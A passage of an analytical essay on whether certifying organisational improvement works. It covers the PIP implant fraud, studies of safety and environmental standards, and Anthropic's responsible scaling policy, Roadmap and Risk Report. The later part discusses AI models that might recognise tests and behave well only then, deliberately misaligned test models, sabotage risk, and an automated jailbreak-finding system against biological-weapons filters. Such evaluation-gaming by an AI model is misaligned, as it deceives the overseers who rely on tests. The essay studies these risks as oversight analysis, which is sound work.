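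The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the first standard written for the Act to reach that stage. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) Once CEN and CENELEC publish the final version and the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. The ISO standard also has a European edition, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 in its Slovenian version. Adoption as a European standard doesn't create that presumption by itself.

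The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the compliance-software company ISOPlanner, refers to "sixteen extra months" for the high-risk paperwork, which matches the delay to December 2027.

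Even in force, the Act would let providers assess their own conformity, without an independent inspector, for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Providers would also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 17 doesn't apply to a general-purpose model merely because the model is very capable, and the Act has separate duties for such models. The European approach still ties the management system to requirements that the company didn't write, which ISO/IEC 42001 does only by referring to whatever other laws apply.

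### The PIP breast implants

Certification can go wrong even when the law sets requirements for the product, as it did with the silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in Europe, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. From 1997 it used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system and the file describing the implant's design.

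The file specified an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone, which no regulator had approved for implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and staff removed the evidence beforehand. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

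The certifier TÜV Rheinland had repeatedly examined PIP's documented quality system, but it had not tested the implants or checked the purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. Improving the documented system would not have helped patients, because the documents described a different product from the one PIP was making.

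Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it should have inspected the deliveries and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required of a notified body, and the Court answered in February 2017 in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15).

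The Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. Whether a patient could claim damages from a negligent notified body was a matter for national law.

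Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In France, where other women had sued, the Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The two outcomes suggest that a victim's position is uncertain when a certifier has followed its procedure but missed the danger.

The first part of the ruling describes a weakness in any audit that relies on what the company chooses to show. The certifier had to investigate further once it had grounds for suspicion, but a company that hides the evidence keeps the certifier from having those grounds. European lawmakers had already seen this problem, and the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples or check them against the approved design.

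An AI auditor could similarly run unannounced tests on the model customers use and compare it with the version the developer submitted for assessment. This would be harder for a model the developer uses only internally, since the auditor would first have to know that it existed.

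## Whether certified organisations are safer

The PIP fraud is only one case, so it is weak evidence about certificates in general. The argument for certifying improvement rests on the claim that organisations which have improved will keep improving. Nobody appears to have tested that claim directly on a large sample, but researchers have compared injuries, pollution and accidents at thousands of sites inside and outside schemes that demand continual improvement.

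### Three explanations for a good record

Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 5. Safer factories may be more likely to apply for a certificate, perhaps because they expect to pass (selection), or the work of getting certified may have made them safer (an effect). There is also symbolic adoption, in which a factory writes the documents the standard requires and otherwise carries on as before. The table shows what each would look like on its own.

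| Explanation | Certified factories, before → after | Other factories, same years |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| Effect | 5 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| Symbolic adoption | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |

A researcher who has only the later figures can't tell whether certification made factories safer or safer factories chose to get certified, because both end with 3 against 5. The distinction may not matter to a customer looking for a safe supplier, but it should matter a great deal to a regulator considering mandatory certification, because the rule would achieve nothing if the difference came entirely from which factories chose to certify.

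Researchers usually separate them with a matched before-and-after comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences. They pair each certified factory with an uncertified one that had a similar size, industry and injury rate beforehand, then compare how injuries changed at each. If injuries fall from 5 to 3 at the certified factory and from 5 to 4 at its match, they attribute a fall of 1 to certification, since whatever helped the match presumably helped both.

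Comparing a certified factory with a similar uncertified one assumes that the two would have changed by the same amount if neither had been certified. That may be false. A factory might apply because it has just hired a manager who cares about safety and who would have reduced injuries anyway. Or it might apply after an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably be better regardless. Matching factories on several years of injuries helps with the bad year but not with the new manager, who doesn't appear in the injury records.

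### Injuries at certified workplaces

The most direct evidence on safety comes from research on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with the US government's injury survey for 1995 to 2016. The survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must answer it. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 American certifications, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. The analysis focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, presumably because the survey had not reached the others at the right times.

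Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional injury was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard. After matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification itself cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

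This estimate is the best evidence that a management-system certificate can make people safer, but it depends on the matches being good. BSI, which like Bureau Veritas sells certification, described it as conclusive proof, which is too strong.

The survey also captures only 40% to 70% of injuries, according to an official estimate that David Michaels, who led the US workplace-safety agency OSHA under President Obama, cited in testimony to Congress. This distorts the comparison if the missing share changes after certification. A workplace that had 100 injuries every year, but recorded 60 of them before certification and 48 afterwards, would show a 20% improvement without being any safer. The figures could also understate a real improvement, since a management system is supposed to improve record-keeping.

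Canadian evidence is similar but less consistent. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, compared 346 firms certified under Ontario's Certificate of Recognition programme with 310 similar uncertified firms between 2009 and 2020. Injuries that kept someone off work fell 28% more at the certified firms (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). High-impact injuries fell 20% more, but injuries that required no time off fell no faster than at uncertified firms.

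The certified firms may have learned to prevent their worst accidents. They may also have become better at finding light duties for injured workers, which turns a lost-time injury into one without lost time. If a group of firms had 20 lost-time injuries and 80 others, reclassifying 28% of the 20 in this way would increase the others by only 7%, which is within the study's margin of error. The American results count somewhat against this second explanation, because cases involving restricted duties fell as well.

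Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured selection may explain part of the result in construction. An earlier study of British Columbia's version of the programme compared certified and uncertified firms but didn't settle why they differed. One of its researchers said in the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries...* that the audit was good at identifying lower-risk firms, but that a different study design would be needed to show whether it caused the change. Employers in British Columbia could also get a 10% rebate on their basic insurance charge, which gave them a reason to seek certification whether or not it improved safety.

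A standard written for another purpose seems to do less for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with companies that didn't, using nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters grew faster and were far less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not. These results give little support to the hope that a well-run company will also be a safe one.

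### ISO 14001 and pollution

In studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, the results can depend heavily on how researchers correct for which organisations choose to certify. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities classed as major sources of air pollution, of which only 151 were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean-air rules.

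Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. But Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced noncompliance by about 25 days a year. Their model first estimates how likely each facility was to join, based on factors such as its size, inspections and past record, and then estimates compliance while allowing for the kind of facility that joins. They estimate that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, so without it the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the model's inference that the facilities that joined had worse prospects of complying.

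The inference may well be right. The result held up in several other statistical models. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those that always or never complied were the least likely. However, a facility certified late in 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, so some of the supposed benefit came before the certificate. Potoski and Prakash also had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities might have joined.

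They found a slightly smaller effect, 6.5 points, among facilities with perfect records. This is mildly encouraging for certifying improvers, because it suggests that a scheme open to weaker performers can do more good than one reserved for the best. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they report that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. But they don't claim that a voluntary standard could replace regulation, or that it would work as well if the law were weaker. That caveat matters for AI, where much of the law is new or still only proposed.

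Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied symbolic adoption directly by measuring how thoroughly certified facilities had implemented ISO 14001. Across the whole sample, certified facilities performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified facilities. Certificates looked the same however well a facility had implemented the standard, so customers could not have used them to choose between certified facilities.

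An average can hide the difference between sites that implement a standard carefully and sites that only write the documents. If half of the certified sites cut pollution by 20% and the other half cut nothing, the average fall is 10%, which a small study may not detect. The careful sites may also have been better run to begin with, in which case the standard caused only part of their improvement.

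### Responsible Care

Of these schemes, Responsible Care in its early years came closest to certifying improvement alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people living far from a plant barely distinguished between chemical companies. So the association made the programme a condition of membership for all its roughly 180 firms.

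*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but required no specific results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by making a small reduction, such as using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the trade association a report signed by the chief executive. Firms could move at their own pace as long as they reported continued progress. They did not need outside verification of these reports, and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

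King later summarised the findings for his business school in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Members had worse environmental performance than non-members and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly. Pollution was still falling across the industry, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A typical member could therefore have earned a trajectory certificate by truthfully reporting that its emissions had fallen, while polluting more than its competitors and falling further behind them.

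King and Lenox suggest that a programme without penalties attracts firms that want to hide poor performance, because membership makes good and bad performers look alike and lets a member that has an accident cite the programme as proof that it took care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied the programme using data on about 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. In one study, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

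Both results could be true. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's point that firms carry out plans when their interests match the public's. An AI developer would also suffer from some catastrophes, but it would bear only a tiny part of the damage from a large one. The accident estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, and 69% is a surprisingly large effect for a programme that nobody enforced.

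The industry eventually reformed the programme by adding a new management system, third-party verification and a way to discipline firms that didn't comply. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak reported in 2005 that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. King cautiously takes this as a sign that the reforms helped, though his own research helped bring them about. Because the industry introduced the reforms together, nobody can say how much of the benefit came from third-party verification.

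### Why the findings conflict

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A company can obey clean-air rules more often without emitting less, since many rules specify equipment and paperwork rather than how much a company may emit. Responsible Care apparently moved pollution and accidents in opposite directions, so a study of only one would misrepresent the programme as a whole.

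The effect of certification also depends on how an organisation was performing beforehand. Nemati (2019) argues that a heavy polluter may seek an ISO 14001 certificate to reduce public pressure and inspections, while a very clean facility may have little pollution left to cut. Certification could therefore have little effect on either kind of facility. OHSAS 18001 attracted safer workplaces, ISO 14001 attracted facilities with mixed records, and Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, so a certificate is not always a sign of a better-than-average organisation.

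The clearest reductions in injuries come from schemes with audits, and the worst result on pollution comes from a scheme in which members assessed their own compliance. But some audits are more demanding than others. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, report complaints that vendors can choose the least thorough testing laboratory under Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security.

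Cihon and colleagues review research showing that the same company may adopt some parts of a standard in earnest and others only on paper. Some studies also find that firms with higher revenues adopt standards more fully because they can afford to. This is modest evidence that the largest AI developers would adopt a standard more fully, since they have plenty of money for compliance staff.

Even the favourable results are weak evidence that organisations that improve keep improving. An average difference between the years before and after certification could come equally from steady progress or from a single improvement in the first year. A workplace that cuts its injuries by 20% and then stays at that level has benefited its workers but is no longer improving. Someone relying on a trajectory certificate needs to know what happens in the third and fifth years.

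### Performance Track

Two American programmes went further than ISO by giving well-managed companies government rewards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the National Environmental Performance Track in June 2000. To join, a facility needed an environmental management system, a good compliance record and a commitment to measurable improvements beyond legal requirements. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the rewards such programmes offered, including fewer inspections, faster permits, lighter penalties and public recognition. Officials hoped weaker firms would copy the leaders to earn the same rewards.

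In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General examined a sample of 30 members of the programme and found that only two had met all of their improvement commitments. Some also did worse than their industry on compliance or toxic releases. A missed commitment isn't always a bad sign, because a facility that aims for a 30% cut and achieves 20% has cut more than one that aims for 5% and achieves it. But the EPA was promoting members as environmental leaders, so those that did worse than their industry should not have been in the programme.

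Coglianese and Nash (2014), writing after the EPA closed the programme in 2009, concluded that the agency had no reliable support for its claims about the programme's benefits. Members stood out for their readiness to engage with government and community groups, but not for their environmental performance. The programme therefore did select for a real difference between companies, but not the one it advertised.

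Assessors who certify AI developers could easily make the same mistake. They may favour a developer that publishes long safety reports, attends summits and answers regulators' letters promptly. Those are good habits, but assessors should check separately whether the developer's safeguards are any harder to break.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. According to ISHN's *Issues trends forecast searching for results*, they rest largely on management-system ideas. Accepted sites are exempt from routine inspections. Sites in the top category are supposed to have injury rates no higher than their industry's average, so the programme sets a minimum safety level as well as a management requirement.

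In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that 32 people had died at 30 participating sites between January 2003 and August 2008. One site had three separate fatal accidents. OSHA let some of these sites stay in the programme, and it kept too few records for GAO to tell whether its regional offices had properly reviewed those sites. GAO also found that 12% of participating sites had at least one injury rate above their industry's average in 2007.

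Thirty-two deaths are not necessarily a bad record for a programme that had more than 2,000 sites by 2008. Judging the record would require the number of workers at those sites and the death rate at similar sites outside the programme. OSHA's response is harder to defend. A fatal accident is strong evidence that a site's management may be worse than the assessors thought, and it should at least lead to a new written assessment. The programme had also more than doubled in size in five years, and OSHA had not worked out how to measure whether it was achieving anything.

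The 12% is a plainer failure, because OSHA had a minimum level it could measure, yet members stayed in the programme without meeting it. An agency that counts membership as a success will be reluctant to expel members.

### Improvement before the visit

Periodic assessment also affects when organisations improve. ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, requires programmes to document how they measure and improve what students learn. Sabir, Abbasi and Islam (2019), in *An electronic data management and analysis application for ABET accreditation*, describe one conscientious approach. Their department scores student outcomes each term, plans a correction for any score below 60% and repeats the cycle four times in two years. They built a database to handle the heavy paperwork.

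Many academic programmes reportedly leave much of their "continuous improvement" work until shortly before the accreditors arrive. Students who take the course in other years get little benefit, but the programme's file may look much the same as if the work had been done steadily. An assessor can make this harder by picking a few months at random from the middle of the period and asking what the organisation measured and changed in each. For an AI developer, the assessor could pick past model releases at random and compare the dates on their safety records with the release dates.

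### From injuries to catastrophes

The injury studies probably apply reasonably well to AI failures that are common and easy to count, such as wrong answers about medicines or leaks of customers' data. A certified management system might plausibly reduce such failures by a fifth, at least if auditors check the system and the standard covers the harm in question.

The effect of certification on rare catastrophes is harder to measure. Suppose that, without certification, each of 300 sites has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year. The expected number of disasters over ten years is then three. If certification prevents a fifth of them, the expected number falls to 2.4, and no study could detect the difference. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could study accidents because chemical plants have so many. Their estimates imply about 4 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, or well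 over 100 a year across 3,000 plants.

Six AI developers are too few for their catastrophe record to show whether certification makes them safer. If each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 55% chance of ten years without one. If certification cut each developer's risk by a fifth, that would rise to 62%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome in both cases, so it would be almost no evidence of whether certification had worked.

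The hazard in these older studies was also fairly stable. If an AI developer's hazard doubles every eight months, as in the earlier example, that growth would cancel a 20% reduction in under three months.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Several leading developers already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and those that don't can copy their competitors' safeguards, so they would improve as well. It might be better to compare products within one company, since a certificate may not cover all of them. Amazon's first certificate, for example, covered only four services. Researchers could test how long the safeguards on covered and uncovered products hold out against the same attackers, before and after certification. This comparison would still be subject to selection bias, since a company probably certifies its best-run products first.

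## Responsible scaling policies: from required safeguards to published goals

A responsible scaling policy links a model's abilities to the safeguards its developer will have in place. It is meant to make the safeguards keep pace with the hazard, which ISO's standards and maturity models don't require.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's policy began as a promise to keep risk at an acceptable level. Since February 2026 it has relied much more on disclosure and published goals, which is the closest any developer has come to asking the public to judge it by its trajectory.

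### The 2023 design

The original policy named capability thresholds, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it set out the safeguards Anthropic would need, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Because an ASL describes safeguards rather than risk, two models at the same ASL can pose very different risks. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment to have measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

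A pause rule delays each model until the safeguards are good enough to keep its risk within the limit. The earlier developer, whose hazard quadrupled every year while its safeguard failure rate halved, exceeded its risk limit of 15 in the second year. Under a pause rule, it would have held back its second model for about five months, until the failure rate had fallen from 5% to 3.75%. The third model, four times as hazardous again, would have had to wait another two years. This protects the public well, but it is very expensive for a company with competitors.

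The rule also required Anthropic to know when a model was near a threshold. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The policy had promised a safety buffer to allow for a sixfold increase in scale, but the tests in one area were not built to provide it because the available techniques couldn't support a confident prediction.

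Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests to six months, and to the problem with the buffer by noting the difficulty in the new policy.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time. The change may have been a sensible correction to an unrealistic requirement, but it shows that a developer can change a standard that it wrote.

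The pause also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

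### What version 3 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain its decisions to proceed. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, usually with target dates, but Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

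| Part of the policy | What Anthropic undertakes | Level or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Level of safeguards |
| Sabotage by a model | Describe the model's capabilities and how Anthropic monitors it | Disclosure only |
| Automated AI research | Pursue the relevant Roadmap goals | Direction |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | Make a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable | Level set by others |
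| Industry-wide recommendations | Try to advance them | Level that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone |
| Risk Reports | Publish them on schedule | Disclosure only |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Set goals and report on progress | Direction |

The first row gives the only fixed level that Anthropic promises to meet, and it applies to safeguards rather than risk. In the Roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping these protections as rigorous as they are now, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. If the hazard doubles and the protections stay equally effective, the remaining risk also doubles.

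The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. One is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which is Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Under its old policy, Anthropic had presented this level of security as its own future commitment.

The policy on automated research changed most. Previously, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, at which AI produces two years of progress, measured at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. A company that reaches this threshold has a more dangerous product than before, but at that point Anthropic commits unilaterally only to pursuing its own goals.

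Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 followed in May. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

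### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones and reduce only the risk from its own models.

Suppose a careful developer poses 10 units of risk and its competitors pose 40 between them. If the careful developer withdraws its model and its customers go without, total risk falls from 50 to 40. But if they all switch to competitors whose safeguards let through twice as much harm, the competitors' risk rises by 20 units and the total rises to 60. In this example, a pause increases total risk if more than half of the use moves to those competitors.

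The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being safer than its competitors and on its customers being quick to switch, both of which Anthropic has an interest in believing. The argument also leaves out how Anthropic's own progress affects the speed of other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

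The second reason concerns honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require months of work or even a pause. The evidence was rarely clear enough to settle whether a model had crossed one. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Despite this determination, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

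Any certificate of safety level has a serious problem if the developer measures its own hazard, because stricter consequences for a bad result increase the temptation to find a good one. Removing the consequences makes it easier for the developer to be candid, but then less happens when it reports a bad result. An outside body could decide when a threshold has been crossed, which would reduce the temptation without removing the consequences.

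Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he expects the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He correctly notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments, but he acknowledges that it was easy to get the opposite impression.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options when it couldn't meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, though they had never thought a pause likely. It could use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more, which is what it did and what they prefer.

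Williams and Freund still see drawbacks in replacing required safeguards with published goals. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and carries on. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the new disclosures. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company let them believe that the pause was binding. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, which would have been cheap and easy to check.

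Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much harsher. He thinks the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He thinks a company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself that its argument is good. The ASL-3 commitment is an exception, but otherwise he seems right about what outsiders can enforce. Under version 2, an outsider could in principle show that Anthropic had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, but version 3 has far fewer requirements that Anthropic could breach.

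### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026 and made a large update on 19 October. Its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished or changed, so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it did, which few companies make so easy.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; two projects, logged on 2 April |
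| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Finish the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Postponed, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met, logged on 8 July; replaced by two new goals |
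| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Mostly met, then retired |
| Build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Pending; expanded in October |

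Starting two security projects did not by itself reduce risk, and Anthropic had been highly confident that it would start them. The data-retention goal was also easy to meet. Many customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect afterwards. Anthropic finished its report three days early and then had until 11 May to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't.

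On 5 May, Anthropic chose not to set another public deadline, explaining that one wouldn't help because it was already undertaking a major project to improve data retention for certain future models. Anthropic may be right, but outsiders now know that it studied a gap in its safeguards and have no date by which it should close that gap.

On the same day, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its mock secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September. This phase was meant to produce a list of the components needed for extreme security, with estimated costs and timelines. Anthropic wanted the staff to work on its broader security upgrade instead, which it expected to improve safety more. If Anthropic was right, the delay made its models safer, but a certifier who counted missed deadlines would have marked the company down for it.

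The other reason it gave was that early discussions had left it doubtful that isolated networks, one of the strongest defences against theft, would be feasible within one to two years, a period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This bad news about risk is the most useful information in the entry.

By October, Anthropic had listed the controls it needed, begun implementing them and built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed work. It had not focused on the physical security included in the original plan.

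The second project checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) and found one harmless glitch as a result. Of the goals met so far, this is the clearest case of a new safeguard in use, though it does not protect against customers misusing an untampered model.

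The policy goal could reduce risk only if governments acted on the proposals. One of the two goals that replaced it is to publish, by 15 January 2027, a proposal on limiting the pace of AI development. Anthropic can also meet this goal by explaining why it decided not to publish one.

Claude's Constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the public version up to date, used it in its assessments of new models and included evidence from interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than planned. A check on samples of training data found no problems that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. This is mildly reassuring, but the goal covered only serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect.

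Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment, the problem of getting models to behave as their developers intend. Its alignment assessments continue, but the Roadmap then had no alignment goal with a target date.

The red-teaming goal, by contrast, was difficult, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. In February it had only moderate confidence that it could build an internal method as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. In 24 comparisons, covering 8 questions on each of 3 generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties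 had taken weeks to months.

This is an impressive improvement in the attack. A better attacker helps Anthropic estimate its safeguard failure rate more accurately and find what to repair, but the rate falls only once Anthropic makes the repairs. The result also suggests that outsiders with similar tools could find in two days what used to take them weeks. Someone who read only the word "completed" might conclude that biological risk had fallen, but the evidence is at least as consistent with a growing threat.

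The pending goals have a different weakness. For the company-wide security upgrade, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and it redacts parts of the public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but the redactions leave Anthropic as the main judge of whether it has met the goal.

The record is good evidence that Anthropic does much of what it plans and explains its changes. It is weak evidence about risk, because none of the goals sets a target for how often safeguards fail or how much harm they let through.

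### The August Risk Report

Risk Reports are supposed to cover that gap. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a safety case for two models, Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

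The argument depends heavily on the last of these claims, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It therefore supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the new ones, and its alignment tests. Each supports a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are meant to justify "very unlikely".

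This is reasonable if the four can't all fail for the same reason. But if models recognise when they are being tested and behave well for that reason, both the earlier models and the new test results could look better than they should. Anthropic lists this among its limitations.

The argument from earlier models also relies on a good record, and it has the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified in software. It depends on the next model resembling the previous ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The record is one piece of evidence in this safety case, which seems appropriate.

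METR reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find flaws in an argument but can't verify the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

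METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its wider study of the company's pace, and had extensive non-public data for that review. It judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

These findings are compatible because a threshold marks an ability, not an amount of harm. The disagreement still matters because outsiders with good access to the evidence were more willing than the developer to believe that a threshold had been crossed, even after version 3 had removed most of the consequences of admitting it.

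### A threshold met on expected progress

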